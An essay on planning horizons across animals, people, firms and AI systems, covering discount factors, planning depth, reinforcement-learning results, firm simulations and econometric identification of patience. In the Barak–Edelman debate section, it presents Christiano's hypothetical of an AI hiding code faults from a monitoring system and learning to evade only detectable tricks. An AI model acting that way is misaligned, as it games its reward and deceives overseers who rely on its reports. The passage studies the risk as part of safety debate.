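# Planning Horizons and Strategic Competence in Animals, Humans and Artificial Agents

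## What is being compared: local success, patience and planning depth

A planning horizon is how far into the future an agent considers the consequences of its actions. The agent may be an animal, a person, a firm, a government or a computer program. Economists, psychologists, biologists and computer scientists study planning horizons, though they often measure different things under that name.

Success over a short span does not guarantee success over a long one. Local effectiveness is success at the immediate task or need. Strategic competence is the ability to choose actions that secure one's aims over the long run, including against rivals and unforeseen change. A company that met every quarterly target but went bankrupt because it never replaced its machinery was locally effective but had little strategic competence.

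Some writers think nearly every known agent resembles that company. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, makes the claim very broadly in *Long Views Are Coming*. He describes history as a competition among organisms, genes and cultures to control the distant future. He argues that this competition has produced subtle and sophisticated behaviour, but that almost all of it concerns the short term. Predators and prey evolved brains that plan over short stretches of a chase or a fight, and human foragers did not plan much further. Farmers came to plan over a year, keeping grain for winter food and spring seed, and Hanson thinks this took a lot of cultural selection. Organisations today can manage modest plans over a few years but do badly at anything much larger or longer. He sees the same pattern in machine-learning systems. Even when developers select them for how a game ends,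 they mostly succeed by reacting to the current situation.

Hanson expects planning spans to keep lengthening. If competition continues, he argues, nations, firms, religions or families that plan well over long spans should eventually outdo those that do not. He calls the date when these long-term planners become dominant "Long View Day". He cites no studies for any stage in this history of planning, so it remains a hypothesis.

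Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about the risks of AI for many years, applies a different standard. Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, lists "being bad at philosophy and long-horizon strategy" among the flaws that make humans unready to build extremely powerful technologies, and adds that people do not realise how incompetent they are. Hanson's forecast depends on relative competence, since the unit that plans further than its rivals wins. For Dai's worry, what matters is whether an agent plans well enough to get through the dangers it faces. A civilisation with no rivals can still lose its future by building a weapon or an engineered organism that it cannot contain, or by letting its values drift until it no longer pursues anything it would have endorsed on reflection. Similarly, a village may plan better than every other village in its valley and still starve in the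 third year of a drought because it stored grain for two.

This difference limits what we can infer from Hanson's forecast. Competition favours the more far-sighted of two firms because the other one fails and drops out. It cannot select for foresight about a disaster that removes all the competitors at once. Planning could therefore improve for centuries under competitive pressure and still be inadequate for a rare danger that threatens everyone.

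### Discount factor, planning depth and evaluation horizon

People may call an agent short-sighted because it cares little about later outcomes, because it plans only a few steps ahead, or because they judged its results early.

The discount factor, written γ (the Greek letter gamma), describes what the agent cares about. It is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent gives to a reward one period later relative to the same reward now. A reward two periods away gets the weight γ², a reward three periods away γ³, and so on. A series of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and onwards is therefore worth

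r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Patience means having a γ close to 1. A common rule of thumb converts γ into an effective span of 1/(1−γ) periods. The weights 1, γ, γ², γ³, … add up to 1/(1−γ), the same total as counting that many periods in full and ignoring the rest. A γ of 0.5 gives a span of 2 periods, 0.9 gives 10, and 0.99 gives 100. Periods beyond this span still count, and with a γ of 0.9 they carry about 35 per cent of the total weight.

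The figure also means little without the length of a period. A γ of 0.9 gives an effective span of ten years if the period is a year, but ten days if it is a day. Hanson gives an example in *Long Views Are Competitive* where the period is a generation. He suggests that each child gets half as much attention because it shares half of a parent's genes. If every generation counted for half as much as the one before it, the effective span would be two generations, including the parent's own.

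Planning depth is how many steps ahead an agent works out consequences before acting. It does not depend on how much the agent cares about the outcome. A chess player who considers her move, the reply and her next move is planning three steps deep.

A chess player calculating ahead has to stop somewhere and judge how good the resulting position is, and she can draw on experience to do so. If a kind of position has led to reward before, she comes to value that kind of position for itself. This is its learned value. She may shelter her king early because doing so has served her well in past games, and benefit twenty moves later without having foreseen any of those moves. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead can therefore appear to plan much further if its learned values are good.

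The evaluation horizon is the span of time over which an observer scores the agent's behaviour. *Long Views Are Competitive* gives several cases in which the score depends on this horizon. A firm whose costs are slightly above its rivals' is fairly sure to survive the next year but less likely to stay profitable for decades. A government concerned only with a two-year pandemic can borrow heavily, let schooling slip and use up public trust. Over a century, its debts, birth rate and quality of institutions matter a great deal, especially compared with those of foreign rivals. A person who cares only about the next 24 hours need not work or eat, and can betray friends without suffering for it.

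Hanson uses these cases to argue that a longer view leaves less room for doing as one likes, because more constraints apply, chiefly competition. The cases also make competence harder to measure, because the same conduct can pass or fail depending on when the observer stops scoring. A statement such as "the firm succeeded" is therefore incomplete without a date.

Hanson's ladder mixes the different measures. The predator's rung is about what a brain works out during a chase. The farmer's rung could be about calculation, or about habits that spread because communities without them went hungry. For organisations, Hanson looks at results, meaning which plans people manage to carry out. An animal or an institution could rank low on one of these measures and high on another.

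### One sack of grain

A small example shows how the measures differ. A household has one sack of grain more than it needs to reach the next harvest. Eating the sack now is worth 1. Sowing it yields three sacks next year, which are worth 3γ today, where γ is the household's discount factor. A household that looks a year ahead therefore sows if 3γ > 1, or γ > 1/3. Some households do not look ahead at all, and some follow a custom, "never eat the seed", without calculating.

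| Household | γ per year | Looks a year ahead? | Worth of sowing, as the household reckons it | What it does with the sack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient planner | 0.9 | Yes | 2.7, against 1 for eating | Sows |
| Impatient planner | 0.3 | Yes | 0.9, against 1 for eating | Eats |
| Patient, but does not look ahead | 0.9 | No | 0, against 1 for eating | Eats |
| Follower of the custom | Any | No | It makes no comparison | Sows |

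The patient household that does not look ahead may care about next year's food as much as anyone in the village. Raising its γ to 0.99 would change nothing, because it does not consider the harvest when it decides. The household that follows the custom might be so impatient that it would eat the sack if it ever worked out the trade-off. It behaves just like the patient planner, and a neighbour could tell them apart only by seeing what each did under changed conditions, such as a different seed yield.

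A household that looks ahead would eat its seed only if it valued next year's food at less than a third of this year's. When households with enough to live on eat their seed, extreme impatience is a possible reason but not the obvious one.

When someone compares the results, the ranking depends on the evaluation horizon. The eaters are ahead 1 to 0 if the observer counts food eaten by midwinter, but the sowers are ahead 3 to 1 once the households have eaten the next harvest.

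The example applies only to a single decision about one spare sack. A household that used the same numbers every year would always sow its spare crop and never eat any of it. Real households do not do this, partly because the first sack of food is worth more to them than the tenth.

### When nobody decides for the whole

The members of a household can decide together what to do with a sack, but a species has no way to make such a decision. Each deer in a population feeds and breeds, and the population's fate is the combined result. No deer, and nothing acting for the herd, weighs its food supply in twenty years against today's grazing. If the deer strip their range and starve, it makes no sense to conclude that the species was impatient or planned too few steps ahead, because a species has neither a discount factor nor a planning depth. An observer can still choose an evaluation horizon,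 such as a thousand years, and record whether the population lasted.

Natural selection acts on results that have already occurred, so it does not plan. Traits become common because their bearers left more descendants than others did. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* groups evolution with free markets as slow methods that are worse at planning in the short run but operate on real outcomes. Faster methods, such as a corporation's internal planning, rely on estimates that can be arbitrarily biased. The slow process then acts as a check on the fast one, since a firm that keeps losing money closes even if its managers believe their plans are sound.

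The custom of keeping seed could have arisen in this way. Villages that ate their seed would have starved, moved away or copied their neighbours, and the rule would have spread without any villager working out that 3γ is greater than 1. If so, Hanson's farmers reached the yearly rung of the ladder without a matching increase in planning depth. A rule that spread this way is reliable only to the extent that the future resembles the past. It can work through a thousand ordinary winters and still not help with a danger that no earlier village met and survived.

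Humanity falls somewhere between the household and the deer. Individuals, firms and governments all plan, but no single body chooses for all of them. Calling humanity strategically incompetent could therefore mean that most people judge the long run badly, or that the people who judge it well cannot combine their efforts.

### Not caring, not seeing and not being able to secure the result

An agent may take a small gain now and forgo a larger one later for any of three reasons. It may give little weight to future rewards (a low γ). It may fail to foresee the larger gain, because it does not look far enough ahead or because it predicts wrongly. Or it may value and foresee the later gain but be unable to secure it because of what others do.

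Two changes to the grain example can show this last possibility, and neither alters the household's patience or foresight. The first is that raiders may take the harvest. If they come with probability p, sowing is worth 3γ(1−p), and a household with a γ of 0.9 does better to eat its seed once p exceeds about 63 per cent.

Suppose instead that three households share equally whatever a common field produces. A household that sows its sack adds 3 to the harvest but gets back only 1, which is worth 0.9 today, so each household eats its seed. If all three had sown, each would have received 3, worth 2.7 today. An observer who saw only the empty seed store might wrongly attribute this to impatience.

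Better forecasts help a household that does not foresee what a harvest would bring, but they do not help the three households around the common field, who need either separate plots or an agreement they can enforce.

Hanson gives all of these explanations. In *Long Views Are Coming* he worries that ordinary humans discount the future, and remarks that planning over longer spans seems simply harder. He blames weak accountability in particular, because a five-year plan that goes wrong can wreck its author's career, while a fifty-year plan can support a long and comfortable career before it fails. His favoured remedy, prediction markets in which people bet on future events, is aimed at poor foresight. *Long Views Are Competitive* instead attributes people's neglect of the long term to "equilibria where collective action problems discourage such attention", as with the common field.

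Hanson also calls the spread of long views a "race to the top" that needs little coordination, because each nation or firm gains by learning to plan further ahead. That is plausible when a nation or firm keeps the gains from its own foresight, but much less so when the gains go to everyone, as when one country pays to reduce a danger to the whole world.

In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026), Dai suggests that skill at small tasks might not extend to large ones, mainly because high-level strategy gets little or no feedback from reality and so depends on human judgement of whether a plan is good. Someone who plans for the next century, for example, will never learn whether the plan worked. Dai still thinks that strategy may be easier to improve than philosophy, because its target is clearer and it merges gradually into lower-level strategy, which is easier to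 train.

A commenter on that post disagreed with the diagnosis. The commenter argued that plenty of people are competent enough to see that building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would be unwise at present, but they lack the power to get the rest of the world to act together. Dai grants that people are bad at large-scale coordination, but he left it out of his later list of human flaws because he wanted to concentrate on failings that seem hard to fix even with help from AI.

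The objection counts against the charge that someone failed to foresee a danger, but it counts less against the charge that they were incompetent. Strategic competence includes achieving one's aims against rivals, and recognising a bad plan is much easier than finding one that would work. Still, a person who sees a danger but lacks the power to avert it has not made a planning error, and looking another ten years ahead would not give her that power.

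## How far ahead it pays to look

A planning horizon is too short if looking further would have led to a better choice. The point at which looking further stops helping depends on the problem and on how well the agent can predict.

### When the agent can predict perfectly

An agent with perfect foresight makes its best choices by looking as far ahead as it can, and its only reason to stop sooner is the computation required. In many problems, though, later information soon stops mattering. One such problem is running a large battery, where the operator buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) defines the "effective planning horizon" as the length beyond which more information adds no profit. *How long is long enough?* (2024) uses a stricter test: a horizon is long enough only if no possible price beyond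 it could change the best decision now. If prices tonight are so high that the operator will empty the battery by midnight in any case, next week's prices do not affect whether to charge it this afternoon.

Being more patient also stops making a difference beyond a certain point. Lefebvre and Durand (2025) explain in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* that in any problem with a finite number of situations and actions, raising γ above a certain value no longer changes the best policy, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. In the example of the single sack of grain, that value is 1/3.

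### When the agent's model is imperfect

Most agents have to estimate how the world works from limited experience. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that such an agent can do better by planning as if it valued future rewards less than it does.

Their agent moves among a set of situations, or states. In each state it picks an action, receives a reward between 0 and some maximum R, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the state and the action. The agent does not know these probabilities. It observes each action n times in each state, counts how often each new state follows, and works out the policy that would be best if those frequencies were the true probabilities.

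Jiang and colleagues separate two discount factors. The agent's true discount factor, γ_eval, determines its score. The agent does its planning with a possibly lower γ. Its loss is how much less its policy earns than the best possible policy, in the real environment and at γ_eval, from whichever starting state makes the gap largest. With probability at least 1−δ, this loss is no more than

R(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n)

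S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and Π is the number of policies that could be best at that γ under some set of probabilities.

The term before the plus sign is the loss from ignoring later rewards. It equals R times the difference between the two effective spans, 1/(1−γ_eval) and 1/(1−γ), so it shrinks to zero as γ rises to γ_eval.

The part after the plus sign is the loss from trusting an inaccurate model, and it grows with γ for two reasons. First, errors compound. An agent planning over an effective span of 10 periods can mispredict about 10 steps, and each mistake can distort its estimate of about 10 periods of reward, which gives a factor of 100. For a span of 100 periods, the factor is 10,000. Second, Π, the set of policies that could be best, grows. When γ is 0, the only such policy is to take the largest immediate reward every time. When γ is close to 1, almost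 any policy could be best under some set of probabilities. With so many candidates, a poor policy is more likely to look good by chance in a small sample, a problem called overfitting.

The table applies the formula to a problem with 10 states, 2 actions, a maximum reward of 1 and a γ_eval of 0.99, after 10,000 observations of each action in each state. It sets δ at 5 per cent and, for simplicity, counts all 1,024 possible policies at every γ.

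| γ used for planning | Cost of ignoring later rewards | Cost of trusting the model | Upper limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98 | 0.2 | 98.2 |
| 0.8 | 95 | 1.3 | 96.3 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 5.2 | 95.2 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 20.9 | 100.9 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 521.8 | 521.8 |

The limit on the loss is lowest at a γ of about 0.9, an effective span of 10 periods, even though the agent's true span is 100. With a million observations, the lowest point would move to about 0.99. But the largest possible loss in this problem is 100, so a guarantee of 95.2 is almost useless for predicting the actual loss. The formula explains why an intermediate horizon can be best, but experiments are needed to establish whether it is.

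Jiang and colleagues therefore generated 1,000 random problems of this size, again with a γ_eval of 0.99. For each problem they created data sets of 5 to 50 runs, each with an agent acting at random for 10 steps, and measured the loss at 11 values of γ. In a typical problem the loss fell and then rose as γ increased. The best γ averaged well below 0.99 and rose as the data sets grew. Random problems like these favour short horizons, because rewards come at every step and an early choice soon stops affecting where the agent is.

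The same pattern appears when an agent knows the rules but has too little time to work out their consequences. In another experiment, the agent chose each move by simulating 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures in RockSample, a standard test problem. An intermediate planning depth earned the most reward in all three cases, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

An agent can look for a suitable γ by building a model from part of its data and testing its plans against the rest. This method performed nearly as well as using the best fixed γ for each amount of data, but Jiang and colleagues warn that a small test sample can make short-sighted policies look better than they are.

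A patient agent may behave like an impatient one because it knows little about the future. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson model agents that do not discount the future but have only noisy estimates of what future events are worth. These agents sensibly adjust each estimate towards what they expected beforehand. If distant events are harder to estimate, the agents adjust those estimates more, so differences between distant outcomes have less influence on their choices.

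### Replanning and partial knowledge

More recent experiments have tested planning depth in world models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the results of actions. In *HaM-World* (2026), the best horizon on four simulated tasks was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 9 to 86 per cent lower than at the system's usual six steps, and planning took three to five times as much computation.

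Six steps can be enough because the agent replans after every step from a fresh observation, so it revises its forecast of the sixth step several times before reaching it. Replanning helps much less when the first step is irreversible. A household that has eaten its seed, for example, cannot correct the mistake by planning again in spring.

A model can predict the next step more accurately and still produce worse long plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model on TwoRoom, a simulated navigation task. The version with the most accurate one-step predictions did worst at planning towards distant goals. That version may have led the planner to commit to extreme moves, but the versions also differed in how much past information they used, and three versions are too few to separate these explanations.

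Lefebvre and Durand studied when an agent loses little by planning only a short way ahead. They built on two measures that Jiang, Singh and Tewari had proposed in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*. One is how much an agent's choice of action can change which state comes next, and the other is how much better it is to be in one state than in another. If actions have no effect on the next state, the agent loses nothing by taking the best immediate reward. For example, a website can ignore tomorrow when choosing today's recommendations if they do not affect what its visitors will want tomorrow.

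Lefebvre and Durand also considered agents that cannot fully observe their situation. Several states look alike to such an agent, so it has less control over what it will see next, and the differences in value between situations tend to average out. It may therefore benefit less from looking further ahead. This depends on the agent's policy still working well in the underlying states, which it may not if the agent cannot tell a safe state from a disastrous one.

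### When a shallow search is enough

Good learned values can make up for shallow planning, as they do for the chess player. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tested a very crude substitute for learned values, the reward an agent would collect by acting at random from then on. At each step, the agent estimates the total reward from taking each possible action and then acting randomly to the end, and picks the action with the highest estimate.

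The study covered 155 environments used to test reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. They were 67 Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen, a set of computer-generated games, and 33 grid worlds from MiniGrid. All were deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always had the same result. In 104 of them (67 per cent), a program could play optimally throughout by always choosing the action whose exact average total reward would be highest if every later action were random.

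This also helped predict where ordinary training would succeed. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found the best play within five million steps in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

Some environments require the agent to look a few steps further. It can try every sequence of k actions and follow each one with m rounds of random play. If there are A actions to choose from, searching one step deeper multiplies the number of sequences by A, so it costs as much as running A times as many random rounds. Laidlaw and colleagues combine the two costs in a single number,

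H = k + log_A(m)

The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives the agent at least an even chance of finding the best policy. The number of steps the agent needs for learning grows with A^H, where A is the number of available actions. In the worst case, it grows with A^T, where T is the full length of the task. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, H is at most 10.2. Learning to play those steps would take about 10²⁵ steps in the worst case, but the PPO algorithm needed fewer than 1.5 million.

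The distant future can matter even when the effective horizon is short. Suppose each correct move earns one point, but the player receives all the points at the end of the game. An agent that looked three moves ahead and ignored everything after that would see no difference between a good move and a bad one. Random play to the end still reveals the difference, because a correct first move adds a point to the average score, so the effective horizon stays short.

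Opening a combination lock is the opposite case, because only one sequence earns a reward. Random play almost never finds it, so the effective horizon is about as long as the task.

The environments lasted only 10 to 200 steps, and none contained an opponent that adapted to the agent. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), extends the approach to environments with randomness. In both cases, the program can restart the game any number of times. A government cannot replay the next century to see which first move works best, so it needs another source for its estimates.

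### Distant goals in a simulation of firms

A firm may know of a better position and still fail to reach it. In *Myopic Search and Temporally Distant Goals*, Albert and Menon (2020) simulated firms that face 12 yes-or-no choices, such as whether an airline should serve meals. In the most complex version, the payoff from each choice depends on all 11 others. Each firm finds the best combination within a certain number of changes from its current one and makes that its goal. The number of changes is the firm's horizon.

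The firm then considers one randomly chosen change at a time. It values a position by adding the position's immediate performance to the goal's performance multiplied by γᵈ, where d is the number of changes still needed to reach the goal. It makes the change if that raises this value.

These results are for the most complex version, at the γ that worked best for each horizon. Performance is given as a percentage of the best possible.

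| Horizon (changes) | Best γ | Performance the goal offered | Firms that reached their goal | Performance the firm achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 84.3 | 100% | 84.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 91.2 | 85% | 90.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 95.1 | 61% | 91.8 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 98.7 | 44% | 91.2 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 99.9 | 33% | 89.2 |
| 12 | 0.8 | 100 | 32% | 89.0 |

Firms with longer horizons found better goals but reached them less often. A horizon of three did best, though only slightly better than five. When each choice depended on six others, a horizon of five did best, followed by eight and twelve. When each choice depended on only one other, horizons of five or more did best. Even firms that ignored the future reached 97 per cent of the maximum in that case.

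Complexity matters because it creates many mediocre positions that no single change can improve. A firm can escape one only by accepting a temporary loss. When Albert and Menon stopped firms with a horizon of three from accepting such losses, the firms' performance fell to 82.8 per cent, the level of firms that ignored the future.

Firms that gave full weight to the future, with a γ of 1, did just as badly as those that ignored it, because a goal was worth the same to them from any distance and they gained nothing by moving closer. Albert and Menon conclude that some short-sightedness is necessary for reaching distant goals, but this follows from how their firms value a goal. A real firm that cared fully about the goal would also care whether it got there. The simulated firms can identify a distant goal but cannot plan the steps to it. A firm that could work out all 12 changes in advance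 would go to the best position.

The more general finding is that intermediate goals help an agent that cannot plan the whole route. *Myopic Search and Distant Goals* (Albert and Menon, 2021), a later version, likewise found that firms with very distant goals tended to get stuck with mediocre strategies. Uncertainty also affects which planning horizon does best. *Temporal Myopia in Strategic Search* (Albert, 2016), an earlier simulation, found that decision makers who disregarded the short term could outperform all others when there was no uncertainty, while short-sighted ones could do best when outcomes were uncertain and decision makers disliked risk.

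### Does chaos limit the value of long plans?

In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that skill brings diminishing returns as plans get longer. They doubted that an AI with long-term goals of its own could defeat humans helped by AIs with only short-term goals, such as writing a piece of software. Many real systems are so chaotic, they argued, that beyond some point the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Sophisticated weather models, for example, lose their advantage over simple ones as the forecast gets longer. Barak and Edelman expected AI to be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive, and thought a firm run entirely by AI might have little advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

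The weather example shows a limit on skilled forecasting, but Barak and Edelman need it to show a limit on how far ahead planning is worthwhile. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain on a particular day next January, but farmers know that winter is coming and store food for it. Planning for winter is worthwhile even though, as Barak and Edelman would expect, knowing that it is coming takes no special skill.

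Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, questioned whether chaos has this effect on the things that matter most. In some systems the influence of the starting point eventually disappears, but wealth and technology have kept growing over long periods and are far from any ceiling. Barak replied that this growth follows a simple trend, which simple models predict best, and that the rest is noise.

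His reply might be right about forecasting, but an agent can also change the trend. If one firm reinvests its profits and grows by 5 per cent a year while another pays out all its profits and stays the same size, after 50 years the first will be more than 11 times as large. Its managers may have had no better forecast than their rivals, as they only needed to care about the result and keep reinvesting.

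Another critic argued that in a conflict, an agent often needs to see only slightly further than its opponent. An army that can predict the weather one day further ahead may choose a better day to attack. A small advantage can also add up over many decisions. Someone with a 51 per cent chance of winning each even-money bet has about a 98 per cent chance of being ahead after 10,000 independent bets.

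The argument from small advantages is convincing where skill still improves prediction. Beyond that range, neither side can predict any further, however clever it is. Long-term strategy also offers few chances to repeat a bet, since a government makes perhaps a handful of decisions per generation that have effects lasting a century. The argument is therefore much more convincing for a series of contests over months or years than for a single hundred-year plan.

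The same critic complained that Barak and Edelman's argument implausibly implies that differences in long-term planning ability hardly matter. They could answer that some skill is necessary but more skill beyond that point adds little. A child would then make a poor chief executive, while a genius might do no better than a capable manager. But this answer assumes that capable humans are close to the limit of useful foresight, and chaos alone does not establish where that limit is.

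Barak and Edelman tried to support this assumption with data from Swedish army entrance tests. Men in medicine and engineering had higher cognitive scores than chief executives and politicians, and they took this to suggest that long-range decisions require less of this kind of ability. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thought this was the weakest part of their case. He argued that chief executives still score well above average, and that companies also choose them for experience and other abilities the tests do not measure. The scores describe who becomes an executive, so measuring what ability contributes would require comparing how well more and less able executives perform in the job.

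Barak and Edelman also argued that AI systems are hard to train on long tasks. If every step has a 1 per cent risk of a dead end, a program has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 steps but only a 0.004 per cent chance of getting through 1,000. The results of Laidlaw and colleagues weaken this as a general rule. In their environments, the difficulty of learning depends on the effective horizon, which is often much shorter than the task. A long task that gives useful signals along the way may not be hard to learn, although the combination lock still is.

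Christiano's main objection was that an AI might acquire long-term aims even if nobody wanted it to plan far ahead. For example, a company might reward an AI for code that performs well in its first hour of use, and the AI might learn to hide faults from the monitoring system. If the company discovers this weeks later and trains the AI to stop, the AI may learn to be honest, or it may learn to avoid only the tricks that people would eventually catch. In the second case, it would be pursuing an aim that extends over weeks. Christiano guessed there was a 40 per cent chance that tampering would become a serious problem if developers kept using roughly the same methods. Edelman and Barak thought that training on short tasks would, by default, produce systems with short-term objectives.

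Christiano's scenario does not require the AI to predict the distant future better than people can. Another participant in the debate pointed out that an AI with no advantage in long-term planning could rely on simple, short plans in areas where it does have an advantage, such as breaking into computer networks.

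## Why behaviour alone does not reveal a planning horizon

An observer usually sees only what an agent does, and has to infer how much it cares about the future (its discount factor) and how far ahead it plans (its planning depth). Even unlimited data on the agent's choices would not determine either value, so economists would say that choices alone do not identify them. An observer can often work out one of them, but only by assuming something about the other or about what the agent wants.

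### The seed-yield test

In the example of the spare sack of grain, which yields three sacks if sown, the patient household that does not look ahead eats its sack. A household that looks ahead but has a discount factor γ of 0.2 also eats its sack, because it values the harvest at 0.6 and eating at 1. As long as the yield stays the same, an observer cannot tell the two households apart by their behaviour.

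Now suppose better seed yields six sacks. The impatient planner values the harvest at 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 and sows, while the household that does not look ahead still eats its seed. If instead the soil is so poor that a sack returns only half a sack, even a patient planner stops sowing, but the household that follows the custom of never eating seed keeps sowing.

| Household | Yield of 0.5 | Yield of 3 | Yield of 6 |
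|---|---|---|---|
| Patient planner (γ = 0.9) | Eats | Sows | Sows |
| Impatient planner (γ = 0.2) | Eats | Eats | Sows |
| Patient, but does not look ahead | Eats | Eats | Eats |
| Follower of the custom | Sows | Sows | Sows |

At any single yield, at least two of these households behave alike. What separates them is how their behaviour changes when the payoff changes.

A neighbour who could vary the yield freely could also estimate γ. A planner switches from eating to sowing when the yield passes 1/γ, so a household that switches at a yield of five has a γ of 0.2 if it values a sack equally in both years and keeps its whole harvest. A household with a γ of 0.9 would also switch at five if it had a 78 per cent chance of losing the harvest to raiders, or if hunger made a sack now worth 4.5 times as much to it as a sack next year. The three households that share the harvest of the common field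 would each switch at a yield of about 3.3 if their γ was 0.9, and a neighbour who did not know about the sharing would estimate their γ at 0.3.

The switching point is therefore a single number that mixes patience with hunger, danger and the behaviour of other people.

### Estimating patience from economic choices

Economists face the same problem when they estimate how patient people and firms are. They often use dynamic discrete choice models, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of a few options, such as repairing a machine or leaving it alone. Each option has an immediate payoff and affects which situation the agent will be in next. The economist can observe how often the agent picks each option in each situation, and how one situation leads to another, but not the payoffs or γ.

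In 1994 the economist John Rust showed that such data do not determine γ without further restrictions. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, confirmed that economists cannot separate γ from the immediate payoffs without assuming something about the agent's preferences. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) credit the general point to Charles Manski, who made it in 1993.

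An economist can pick any γ and then adjust the payoffs to fit the choices. Suppose a household sows and eats equally often when the yield is three, which suggests that it values the two options equally. If its γ is 0.9, a sack eaten today must be worth 2.7 times as much to it as a sack eaten next year. If its γ is 0.3, the figure must be 0.9. Both accounts fit perfectly. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) explains that, once the economist has fixed the payoff of one option as a baseline, exactly one set of payoffs reproduces the data for each γ from 0 up to, but not including, 1. No data on choices could therefore refute the model.

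Counting equations leads to the same conclusion. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2025) counts 2JK equations and 2JK + J + 1 unknowns in a problem with J situations and K options. Fixing the payoff of one option in every situation adds J equations, which is still one too few.

Most studies avoid this problem by assuming a discount factor, γ, between 0.9 and 0.99. Hao and colleagues note that studies that estimate γ often find lower values, and that the choice of γ can substantially change a model's predictions about a policy. When a study reports a value such as 0.95, it helps to check whether it was estimated or assumed.

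#### Extra assumptions that narrow the range

One remedy is to compare two situations that have the same immediate payoff but different futures. Abbring and Daljord give an example from Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. In their example, patients paid 25 per cent of the cost of additional drugs while their total drug spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, then the full cost until the total reached $5,726. A patient who ignored the future would cut back only after passing $2,510, whereas one who looked ahead would start as she approached that point, while her drugs still cost her the same.

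Abbring and Daljord proved that a comparison of this kind in general only narrows γ to a list of separate values, although many economists had assumed that it fixes γ. In one of their examples, with three situations and two options, a γ of 0.34 and a γ of 0.95 explain the same choices equally well, even though their effective spans are about 1.5 and 20 periods. The agent's response depends on γ multiplied by a difference in future value, and that difference also depends on γ. As γ rises, the predicted response can grow and then shrink, so two values of γ can predict the same observed response. The ambiguity disappears in some simpler problems, such as those in which one option, like replacing a machine, wipes out the effects of earlier choices.

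Hao and colleagues use weaker assumptions about payoffs, for example that a crop's payoff to a farmer rises with its market profitability. They applied this assumption to crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. For farmers who planted corn after corn about 40 per cent of the time, it limited γ to between 0.681 and 0.848. This gives an effective span of about three to seven years, well below the ten to a hundred years implied by a γ of 0.9 to 0.99.

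A deadline can also help identify the discount factor, γ. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions* (Liu and Lin, 2026) considers a firm that decides at regular dates whether to repair a machine, under a contract that will eventually end. The immediate costs and benefits of a repair stay the same throughout, so if the firm's choices change from one date to the next while the machine's condition does not, the change must come from the value of the future. Comparing two dates gives only γ multiplied by the change in future value, so any γ still fits. A third date gives a second comparison, which can be enough to separate γ from the change in future value.

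In their example the machine is either in good condition or worn. If the firm leaves it alone, the chance that it will be worn next period is 25 per cent for a good machine and 75 per cent for a worn one. A repair lowers both figures by 20 percentage points. The firm repairs with these probabilities:

| Date | Machine in good condition | Worn machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.15% | 57.67% |
| 2 | 27.19% | 60.23% |
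| 3 | 33.63% | 67.26% |

Liu and Lin show that

z₁ = γ × [d(h₂ − h₃) + ρz₂]

Here z₁ is the log odds of a repair at date 1 minus the log odds at date 2, for a machine in the same condition, and z₂ is the same difference between dates 2 and 3. The effect of a repair on the chance of wear is d, or −0.2. The extra chance of future wear that comes from a machine being worn now is ρ, or 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The remaining term, h, is the gap between a worn and a good machine in −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability of a repair. This quantity measures how much the option of repairing adds to the machine's value. For a machine in good condition, the equation becomes

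−0.1057 = γ × [(−0.2 × −0.1021) + (0.5 × −0.3051)] = γ × −0.1321

and γ is 0.8.

If the firm had made the same choices at all three dates, any value of γ would have fitted them. More complicated machines can require observations at four or five dates, and even then a precise estimate may need enormous amounts of data. In one of Liu and Lin's simulations, which had four machine conditions and a true γ of 0.8, the typical error was still 0.055 after a million simulated histories. An error of that size would change the estimated effective span from five periods to about four or about seven.

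All of these methods assume that the agent looks all the way ahead and correctly weighs what it sees. An Iowa farmer who cared deeply about the next decade but worked out a crop's consequences only two years ahead would probably appear impatient. The methods also assume that unobserved influences on each choice, such as a passing mood or a broken tractor, follow a particular pattern. Abbring and Daljord report that if economists drop that assumption almost entirely, every γ again fits the observed choices.

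### Inferring rewards when the discounting is unusual

Computer scientists have studied a related problem called inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Most of this work assumes that agents discount future rewards exponentially, with a constant factor γ. Experiments suggest that people's behaviour is closer to hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t periods away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how steeply the weight falls.

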